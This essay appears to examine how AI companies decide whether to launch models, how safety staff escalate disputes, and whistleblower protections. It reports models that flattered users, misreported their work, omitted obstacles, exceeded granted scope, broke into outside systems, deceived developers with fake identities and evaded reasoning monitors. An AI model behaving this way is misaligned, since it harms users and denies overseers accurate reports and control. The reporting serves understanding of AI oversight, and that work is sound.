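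The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. If so, the earlier results were still useful. But anyone who suspected that late changes had made a model worse would have had even less time to prove it.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, five days after the report appeared. Outsiders also had less published evidence to check that spring. *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), a news story about OpenAI releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report, described a broader decline in what leading companies disclosed. Some, such as Google, had been slow to publish their reports, and others had left out the usual detail.

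### The update that flattered users

A dispute later that month was about the type of evidence as well as the time available. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. A week later, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in a post-mortem, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

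In reinforcement learning, reward signals score a model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI concluded that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But many people enjoy flattery, so the A/B tests were a poor way to detect sycophancy, which probably improved the results. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

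Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and its favourable measurements, and it launched the update, a decision it described in its post-mortem as "the wrong call".

In The New York Times that November, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI had tested several versions of the update, and that people who used the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. If this is accurate, the testers had come much closer to identifying the problem than the post-mortem suggests. But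 they had no measurement to weigh against the figures on how often users returned.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Executives may have seen little danger in trying the model because OpenAI could replace it so quickly. But ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week at the time, and the company could not undo any decisions they had already made on the model's advice.

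Afterwards OpenAI changed its launch rules. It promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and problems with a model's personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to act on testers' impressions when necessary, even if A/B tests looked good. This lowered the standard of proof for safety staff, who would no longer need quantitative evidence to object. OpenAI did not explain in the post-mortem how strong an impression had to be, so executives could still dismiss one as too weak.

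### A model that OpenAI could not withdraw

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, indefinitely postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, run and modify on their own computers. The launch had been due the following week, but Altman delayed it for more safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

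He said OpenAI needed to review high-risk areas and didn't know how long this would take. He did not say that anyone had found a danger, so the burden of proof was on the people who wanted to launch, as the *C*/*L* calculation suggests it should be when a company cannot correct its mistake.

OpenAI then tried to find out how much damage someone could do by misusing the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Even this version did not reach the High level, and OpenAI released the model on 5 August. The delay was probably easier to accept than one to a major ChatGPT launch, because a free model earns little money directly. Still, OpenAI put off a launch planned for the following week without first having proof of harm.

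### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, weeks after the first version of Astra. It cancelled the release on 28 September because of problems its researchers had raised during internal testing. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal story *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the launch had been days or weeks away. The new model wrote better than OpenAI's earlier models and was better at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

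Saachi Jain, by then head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It was also worse at "scope authorization", OpenAI's term for staying within what the user has allowed. It would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also reported that the model did not check back with users for further directions.

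Going beyond instructions is worse when an agent also leaves the action out of its report, because the user may not know that anything needs repair. If the agent reports the action accurately, the user can often repair the damage.

These faults were also hard to separate from what made the model useful. GPT-6.1 had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). In a statement quoted in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026), Jain said OpenAI wanted a model that stayed within scope but also avoided "laziness" when a task became difficult. An agent that asks permission at every step is safer but much less useful, so a product team could easily have argued for accepting some extra risk. The phrase "didn't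 quite meet the bar" suggests that the model failed narrowly, but outsiders would need the scores and the pass mark to know whether it did.

Cancelling had downsides for OpenAI. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, as Jackson reported. But some of the company's spending on GPT-6.1 was still useful, because it planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Customers could also keep using the first version of Astra.

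### What had changed by 2026

| Launch | Evidence for waiting | Time left | Cost of stopping | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Complaints about rushed tests, no known failure | About a week for the main tests | Missing a date set by leaders, just before a rival's event | OpenAI's leaders set the date | Launched on time |
| o3, April 2025 | Testers' worries about short evaluations | Less than a week for some testers | Delay to a major new model | OpenAI, no individual reported | Launched |
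| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers' impressions | Unclear | Giving up a version that users seemed to prefer | OpenAI, no individual named | Launched, then withdrawn within days |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Unfinished review, no way to recall the model | About a week | Probably modest | Altman announced the delay | Delayed, then launched |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results on alignment tests | Days or weeks | Bad timing and some lost customers, but an earlier Astra was on sale | OpenAI, with Jain explaining the decision | Cancelled |

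The cases differed more in the evidence than in the time available. In 2024 and 2025 the objectors mostly had complaints about the process or a sense that something was wrong, while the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 had poor results from tests that the company already used. Shortage of time does not explain the different outcomes, because OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 with the launch perhaps only days away, and it still gave some outside testers very little time in 2026. Apollo, for example, had three days with the first Astra.

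So the burden of proof may not have moved at all. Perhaps safety staff still had to show that a model was dangerous, and in September 2026 they could. The release of the first Astra earlier that month supports this reading. Transformer, a news publication about AI, wrote that researchers could not understand or confidently control the model's dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI accepted this uncertainty, and the weaker monitoring, because Astra had done better than its predecessor in most alignment tests. It stopped GPT-6.1, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and scope.

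On the other hand, Jain told Zeff that GPT-6.1 was not reliable enough to release safely, which suggests that the model had to be shown to be reliable enough before launch. OpenAI had also added deception to its list of possible reasons to block a launch after the sycophancy episode. Because GPT-6.1 had failed measured tests, its cancellation doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep its other promise, to stop a launch based on testers' impressions.

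After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI tightened its standards again by strengthening its alignment training and raising the thresholds for it, as it explained before Astra's release. The higher thresholds may have given researchers a clearer standard to cite when GPT-6.1 performed badly.

Events outside the launch review would also have made it hard to defend releasing a model with known problems of honesty and scope in the week of the cancellation. Kobie listed several recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, or leaked images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before the cancellation, according to NPR, and Altman was among the industry leaders calling for a slowdown. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the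 day after the cancellation.

Commercial pressure is harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. That gives each company a reason to avoid another public accident, but also a reason to show investors that it is still ahead. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as a way of making the model sound powerful, but he pointed out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems, which makes that explanation less likely.

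Stronger evidence, new rules, public incidents, executives' own alarm and the small loss from dropping an incremental update all favoured cancellation at once, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which was decisive. It would be much better evidence that the burden of proof had shifted if, in a month without new rules or public incidents, a major model were cancelled over a tester's objection that no measurements supported.

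OpenAI's next release makes it less certain how large the change was. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it offered the new Astra to customers for their "hardest projects". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reviews the system card's findings. Astra 6.2 performed about as well as the first Astra in most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

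Leaving obstacles out of a report resembles the dishonesty that Jain described in GPT-6.1, so a regression on one measure of honesty was evidently not enough to stop a release. Astra 6.2 may have regressed much less than GPT-6.1, or it may have avoided GPT-6.1's other problem, with scope. Going by OpenAI's description, cancelling Astra 6.2 would also have denied customers a bigger improvement, and it would have been the company's second cancellation in a row. Mowshowitz argued that similar alignment scores were bad news, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models become more capable.

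### Whether a company should make these decisions alone

Jackson thought that OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 but that no private company should have been making the decision. Companies have strong financial reasons to offer the best model on the market, and a careful company cannot stop a rival from taking advantage of its delay. He also distrusted OpenAI in particular because it had repeatedly failed to secure its models and had apparently taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

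A reader replied that because OpenAI had created the model, only OpenAI could decide not to release it. This is a fair point about cancellations, which few people would want a government to forbid. But Jackson mainly objects to letting a company approve its own releases. A company could keep its right to cancel a model even if it needed someone else's permission to sell one.

Since 1938, American law has required manufacturers to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before they sell it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market, and the officials who judge the evidence earn nothing from the drug's sales. A similar rule for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer, even when its executives wanted to launch quickly. Safety staff would also benefit, since a test that a regulator required would not count against the limited friction they can create over launches.

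A regulator would still have to judge the same imperfect tests that a company's own staff disagree about. On the day that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the first Astra, already on sale, attacked targets without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which might make these attacks less alarming. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found them concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

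Companies could also agree on common limits. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wrote that it was in "everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability", according to The Stack. He wanted to avoid a race in which each company accepts models that are harder to monitor because its rivals do. Without such an agreement, companies make different judgements. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down.

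Requiring approval only for public releases would also miss some of the most serious incidents of 2026. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were in internal testing at OpenAI. To prevent that kind of accident, a regulator would have to require evidence of safety before a company trained or tested a model.

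## When and how safety staff escalate

Safety staff who lose an argument with a product team can drop it or escalate it to someone with more authority than either team. A product lead can add a filter but usually can't move a launch date that the chief executive has announced, so safety staff who want a later date have to escalate.

Escalation can strain working relationships even when it succeeds. A product lead whose boss overruled her will probably remember it when the same safety engineer later wants a favour. Escalation therefore makes most sense when the lead lacks the authority to agree, or when the company could not repair the harm after launch. If engineers can fix a fault in the next version, a promise to do so may be almost as good as winning the dispute.

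### Seven steps

| Step | What it can achieve | What it costs the person | Whether it works twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product lead | A change to a feature, filter or schedule that the lead controls | A little goodwill | Yes, at every launch |
| Executive | A new launch date, more staff or more computing power | Goodwill with the product team, and credibility if the worry proves unfounded | Yes, but each weak case makes the next one harder |
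| Formal safety committee | Written advice to the people who decide | Time spent preparing evidence, and a lasting record of the objection | Yes, with new evidence |
| Board | Reversal of a decision, or removal of an executive | The trust of the executives whom the person went around | Rarely |
| Regulator | An investigation, a fine or a demand for records | Often the person's future at the company, even with legal protection | Legally yes, but few people try |
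| Public statement | Attention from lawmakers, customers and colleagues | Possible dismissal, or a lawsuit over confidential information | Yes, while people still listen |
| Resignation | Publicity, and the loss of someone the company needs | Salary, unvested shares and access to information | Once per employer |

The first three steps mostly use up the team's friction budget. From the board onwards, the employee increasingly pays in person.

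Even a committee that can only advise, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, creates a record. Executives who overrule written advice know that a director, a regulator or a court may read it later. But a committee needs time, so someone who learns of a serious flaw three days before a launch may have to go straight to an executive.

The last three steps can come in any order. An employee who resigns can still go to a regulator or the press, but loses most of the standing that made the first four steps useful. Anyone considering resigning over a dispute therefore has good reason to try the internal steps first.

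### Voice, exit and the threat to leave

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think an organisation is getting worse can use voice, which means trying to change it by complaining or arguing, or exit, which means leaving. The first six steps in the table are forms of voice and the seventh is exit. Managers who see ten people leave know that something is wrong but may not know what. An argument gives them more information but is easier to ignore.

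Hirschman thought that voice works better when exit is possible, because managers then have something to lose by not listening. A little arithmetic shows why the threat can carry more weight than the departure. Suppose that losing a researcher would cost a company *V*, that the concession she wants would cost *C*, and that executives think there is a probability *p* that she will really go. Conceding is worthwhile for them if

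$$pV > C$$

If losing a researcher would cost the company $20 million and conceding would cost $5 million, executives should concede when they think her threat to leave is more than 25% likely to be real. If ten such researchers threatened to leave together, the threshold would fall to 2.5%. But a researcher who threatens to leave and then stays makes executives less likely to believe the next threat. Once a researcher has left, a concession won't bring her back, so her departure matters mainly if it makes executives expect others to follow.

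OpenAI's staff made the most effective threat of this kind in November 2023, after the board fired Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the threat was believable and they would have given up little by leaving. Altman was back within five days, and almost nobody had to leave. The staff used the threat against the directors who were supposed to oversee Altman, so threatening to leave does not always promote caution.

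Hirschman also described how critics can lose influence when nobody expects them to leave. Some officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters, whose objections everyone could predict and discount. A safety researcher who objects to every launch and never threatens to resign could be discounted in the same way.

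Resigning is a poor way to escape a harm that affects everyone. A researcher who thinks AI might kill everyone faces the same danger after resigning and has less chance to reduce it. Hirschman recognised this as a reason to stay and argue, but it can also be an excuse for someone who wants to keep their salary.

### What reaches the board

A board can overrule a chief executive, but it depends heavily on the chief executive for information. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that he had not told the board about ChatGPT's launch in advance and had misled it several times about the company's safety standards (Lazzaro, 2024). She said this made it practically impossible for the directors to judge how well the company's few formal safety processes were working.

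The Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey gave two examples in March 2025, both from 2022. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to approve risky releases. Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the documents, she found approval for only one. Microsoft also tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Altman did not mention the test at a long meeting of OpenAI's board, and a director heard about it from an employee afterwards.

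That employee went straight to the board and needed only a short conversation. The information gave the directors another reason to doubt what Altman told them, but it came too late to stop the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that the joint board also did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. Microsoft initially disputed his account.

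OpenAI's later board disagreed with Toner about how much safety had mattered. WilmerHale, the law firm it hired to review Altman's dismissal, concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown of trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because directors may lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety approvals without believing that any particular product is dangerous.

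Whatever their reasons, the directors used their greatest power and had to reverse themselves within a week. An employee who takes a dispute to the board should therefore consider whether the board could survive a fight with the chief executive, as well as whether it has the legal right to overrule him.

### Leaving over a decision or over a direction

Some people resign over a single decision, while others leave because they reject the company's overall direction. Two of the departures in the second week of February 2026 are examples. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in The New York Times that she had resigned on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what users had told the chatbot in confidence, and she suggested other ways to fund the service. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research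 team at Anthropic, published a letter saying that the world was in peril from several crises at once and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions.

OpenAI could have answered Hitzig by dropping the advertisements or accepting one of her alternatives. It is much less clear what Anthropic could have changed to keep Sharma. A departure over a specific decision is also better evidence of how a company settles disputes, because outsiders can look up what it decided and what it did afterwards.

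Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 mainly over the company's direction. He wrote that he had long disagreed with its leaders about core priorities and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Part of this complaint was that his superalignment team had struggled to get computing power. Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and 11 days after Leike's post the company announced a new board safety committee. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, which strengthened a competitor. That risk is part of why a threat to leave can put pressure on an employer.

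The publicity around that month's departures quickly changed one practice. Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the condition and released former employees from it. Unlike the priorities Leike had objected to, the condition was easy to reverse and very hard to defend.

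When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he criticized both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked. Nolan reported that he thought OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

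Within days, on 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development over nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The industry had been moving that way for weeks, so Coxon may have changed the timing more than the outcome. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's chief scientist had called for voluntary steps to slow down just before Coxon resigned.

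David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in The Atlantic on 3 October that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next, which left too little time for care, and he blamed its culture more than any missing rule. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument, that releasing products and then fixing the problems "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He argued that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

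Robinson's objection shows the limits of ordinary escalation. He could have won an argument about any of those 12 launches without changing the method behind them all, which was to learn from failures after release. An executive can delay a product for a month, but only the people who run the company can decide to abandon that method, and they had built OpenAI's success on it.

### Pressure from people who stay

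Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon without leaving the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing models and wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

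Their support made Coxon harder to dismiss as an unhappy former employee, and both kept their access to Anthropic's models and managers. They could also still threaten to leave. But Anthropic's leaders often describe similar dangers themselves, so agreeing with Coxon about the risk was probably safer than publicly demanding that the company cancel a particular model.

Employees who raise concerns together each take less risk. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", Nolan reported. It asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Of the signers, 394 were OpenAI employees, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by three of their former colleagues, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A company can dismiss one critic much more easily than 394, and worried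 employees can see from the number how many others feel the same way.

Signing a letter requires little sacrifice, however, so executives may doubt how strongly the signers feel. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training that summer, but they were also investigating their models' break-ins at the time. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

Some researchers have more direct leverage. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that competition for the best researchers had driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and that an OpenAI investor thought AI chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers. In the formula, *V* is very large for them.

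Curi described political results from staff pressure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. In *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, Lovely (2026) drew on internal messages about the same kind of pressure. Staff also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that internal debate was good, but that the pace of its technology's progress ultimately drove the company's positions. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to a growing political backlash.

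These concessions were fairly cheap. Cancelling a donation saves money, at least in the short run, while cancelling a major model can drive away customers. The researchers who make models more capable have the most leverage. If an evaluator on a safety team leaves, the next product may not be delayed, so an executive who cares only about the schedule has little reason to give way when an evaluator threatens to quit.

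Employees who fear dismissal can talk to reporters anonymously. The sources for Mills's article of 24 November 2026 said OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had proved difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Staff were also debating a middle course of keeping the best models for internal use. One researcher feared that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many current safety methods.

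Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This seems to conflict with Marks's remark that senior people worry more, although he may have had senior researchers in mind. Executives can also be very worried and still believe their company has to keep up with its rivals.

In reply, OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic's spokesperson challenged the idea of a middle course, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that Anthropic's responsibility began in training. To show that the company was willing to hold back, the spokesperson cited a delay in the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Six days later, Anthropic paused general release of its new advanced models. The article may have added to the pressure to pause, but the training delay suggests that Anthropic was already moving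 in that direction.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling "sensitive information outside established company procedures". Reports named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) noted that all three had recently posted about AI safety. On 11 September, 20 days before he lost his job, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

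Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had invited to examine it. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets.

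Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for having access to an executive's email. The three wrote in their letter that the company had given her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She had once opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI denied punishing the three fired employees for speaking up. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but gave no specific reasons. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

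Outsiders can't determine whether OpenAI retaliated against the three without evidence the company has kept private. The timing makes retaliation plausible, but hundreds of other OpenAI employees had signed the July letter and many had spoken publicly, so public criticism alone probably doesn't explain why the company chose these three. OpenAI also has a legitimate safety reason to guard its secrets. The three themselves complained that a leak to The Information about less monitorable models had undermined their work on common limits for the industry. They deny being behind the leak.

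Both sides may be describing the same conversations. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", so an employee could share something with METR believing it was part of the job, and a manager could later decide it was a breach. The three asked for clear written rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators. Such rules would have made the disagreement much less likely.

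After OpenAI removed them, they escalated internally by addressing their letter to the company's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and a third oversight body. OpenAI did not reinstate them, but it replied that it agreed with their recommendations, including continued access for outside evaluators.

The dismissals could discourage escalation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conduct is safe, and their easiest precaution is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. Wang warned those who remained that they "could be next, without being told why".

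### Whistleblower rules and internal channels

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers from punishing some safety staff for reporting either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. These staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and update officers and directors every quarter.

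If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the law also requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. This matters to people who, like Korbak, say they received no written reasons.

But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon, who researched how to train models, might not have qualified. An older California law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Lawbreaking now includes a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires developers to follow them. But no law forbids what Coxon complained about, which was that two companies were racing towards something dangerous.

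In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to tolerate public warnings if no adequate channel existed.

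SB 53 met only part of this request. It does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. Conversations with METR also fall outside the listed channels, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. The law covers only catastrophic risks, so a tester who thinks a chatbot is harming lonely users one at a time would have to rely on other laws.

The European Union's rules are broader in some respects, though they still require a suspected breach of the law. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and it can protect a public statement if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

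Securities law gives American employees another way to escalate concerns. In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's staff agreements illegally discouraged people from contacting regulators. Anthropic was a public company by November 2026, so federal law protects its employees if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. This protection would cover a researcher who believes Anthropic is misleading investors about its safeguards, but not one who thinks the company is knowingly taking a risk it has honestly disclosed.

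Staff can use internal channels to raise disputes that the law doesn't cover. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that staff can use to report suspected breaches of the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to directors if the complaint was about the officer. In the policy, Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

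These channels work best when someone has broken a rule. They are much less useful to a safety engineer who thinks executives followed every procedure and still made a reckless decision. A ban on retaliation is also hard to enforce against milder forms, such as when a manager stops inviting a critic to early design meetings without mentioning the complaint.

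## Safety as a service to the business and safety as an independent check

How a company organises its safety team affects how much the team depends on the people whose work it reviews. For example, a manager who controls the invitations to design meetings can keep a critic out. On the service view, a safety team exists to help product teams ship well, and its success is measured by how useful it is to them. An independent check is a safety team whose reporting line, budget and powers do not depend on the teams it reviews. Many arrangements fall between the two.

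| Question | Service view | Mixed form | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the team report to? | An executive who also runs research or products | A product lead day to day, but a safety manager for pay and promotion | The board, or an executive with no launches to deliver |
| Who funds it? | The research or product budget | A central budget that executives share out each year | A separate budget that product leaders cannot cut |
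| What counts as good work? | Launches that went smoothly and problems the team fixed | Both fixes and accurate warnings | Risks found and warnings that proved accurate |
| Can it stop a launch? | No, it can only advise | It can force the decision up to a senior executive | Yes |

A single team can fit different columns on different questions. For example, it might have a veto but be funded by the executive whose launches it can stop. Such a team will probably use its veto less than its written powers suggest, because that executive can leave the team's vacancies unfilled the following year.

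### The service view and the risk of capture

A product team has little reason to hide its plans from people who help it launch, so safety staff in a service role can hear about a feature early in its design, when it is still easy to change. They also learn things that nobody writes in a formal report, such as which test the engineers don't trust. Because they know the code and the schedule, they can often suggest a fix where an outsider could only object. They can also easily present safety as product quality, because quality is already their job.

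Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a version of this argument in July 2026, when he put the company's safety teams under its vice-president of research. According to Zeff in WIRED, Chen told staff in a memo that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. In a statement, Chen said safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This argument becomes stronger as release cycles shorten. When a model takes six months to go from training to release, a separate team can spend the last month reviewing it, but in a six-week cycle, reviewers who arrive at the end have to rush or hold up everyone else.

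Research on banks supports the idea that experts need to be useful. Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo followed risk managers at two British banks for five years for *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015). They found that risk managers competed with other specialists for executives' attention and could gain it by adapting reports, models and other tools that managers then used in their own decisions. These tools contributed to their influence alongside formal position and personal contacts, which earlier research had mostly emphasized.

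The study covered only two banks, so it can't show how common this is, and it measured influence rather than whether losses were prevented. A risk manager who revises a report until executives like it may remove the parts they least want to read.

The main objection to treating safety as a service to the business is that a product team can capture a safety team, as an industry can capture its regulator. Economists call a regulator captured when it starts to act in the industry's interest. This can happen to a safety team without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a product lead's opinion affects a safety engineer's promotion, and the engineer has agreed to a small compromise at each of the last five launches. A sixth compromise will look reasonable next to those five, even if the engineer would have rejected it on their first day.

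### The independent check and the risk of isolation

Staff whose pay and budget don't depend on a launch can report an unwelcome finding without putting either at risk. A separate team can also take responsibility for risks across the whole company. When each product team has its own safety staff, every group may do its part well and still miss a danger that arises from the combination. A named owner would at least know whom to ask when information is scattered across teams. Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and business, quoted a former OpenAI employee who said that information about safety procedures was so divided that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

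David Robinson, who used to write OpenAI's safety reports, wants AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International. Industries like nuclear power usually separate the people who approve risky operations from those who must meet a schedule. NASA's space shuttle programme shows how dangerous it can be to leave these roles combined.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to assess the damage, but managers refused. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that the engineers had been left having to prove the shuttle was unsafe without the photographs that might have proved it.

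NASA had safety staff in the important meetings, but the investigators found that these staff mostly accepted the analysis and raised few questions. They relied on the shuttle programme for money, so worries about cost and schedule could easily affect their judgement. They also lacked the means to do detailed analysis, so the people they argued with almost always knew more. They therefore had the main weakness of a service, which is depending on the people they were supposed to question, as well as the main weakness of an independent check, which is knowing too little to question them well.

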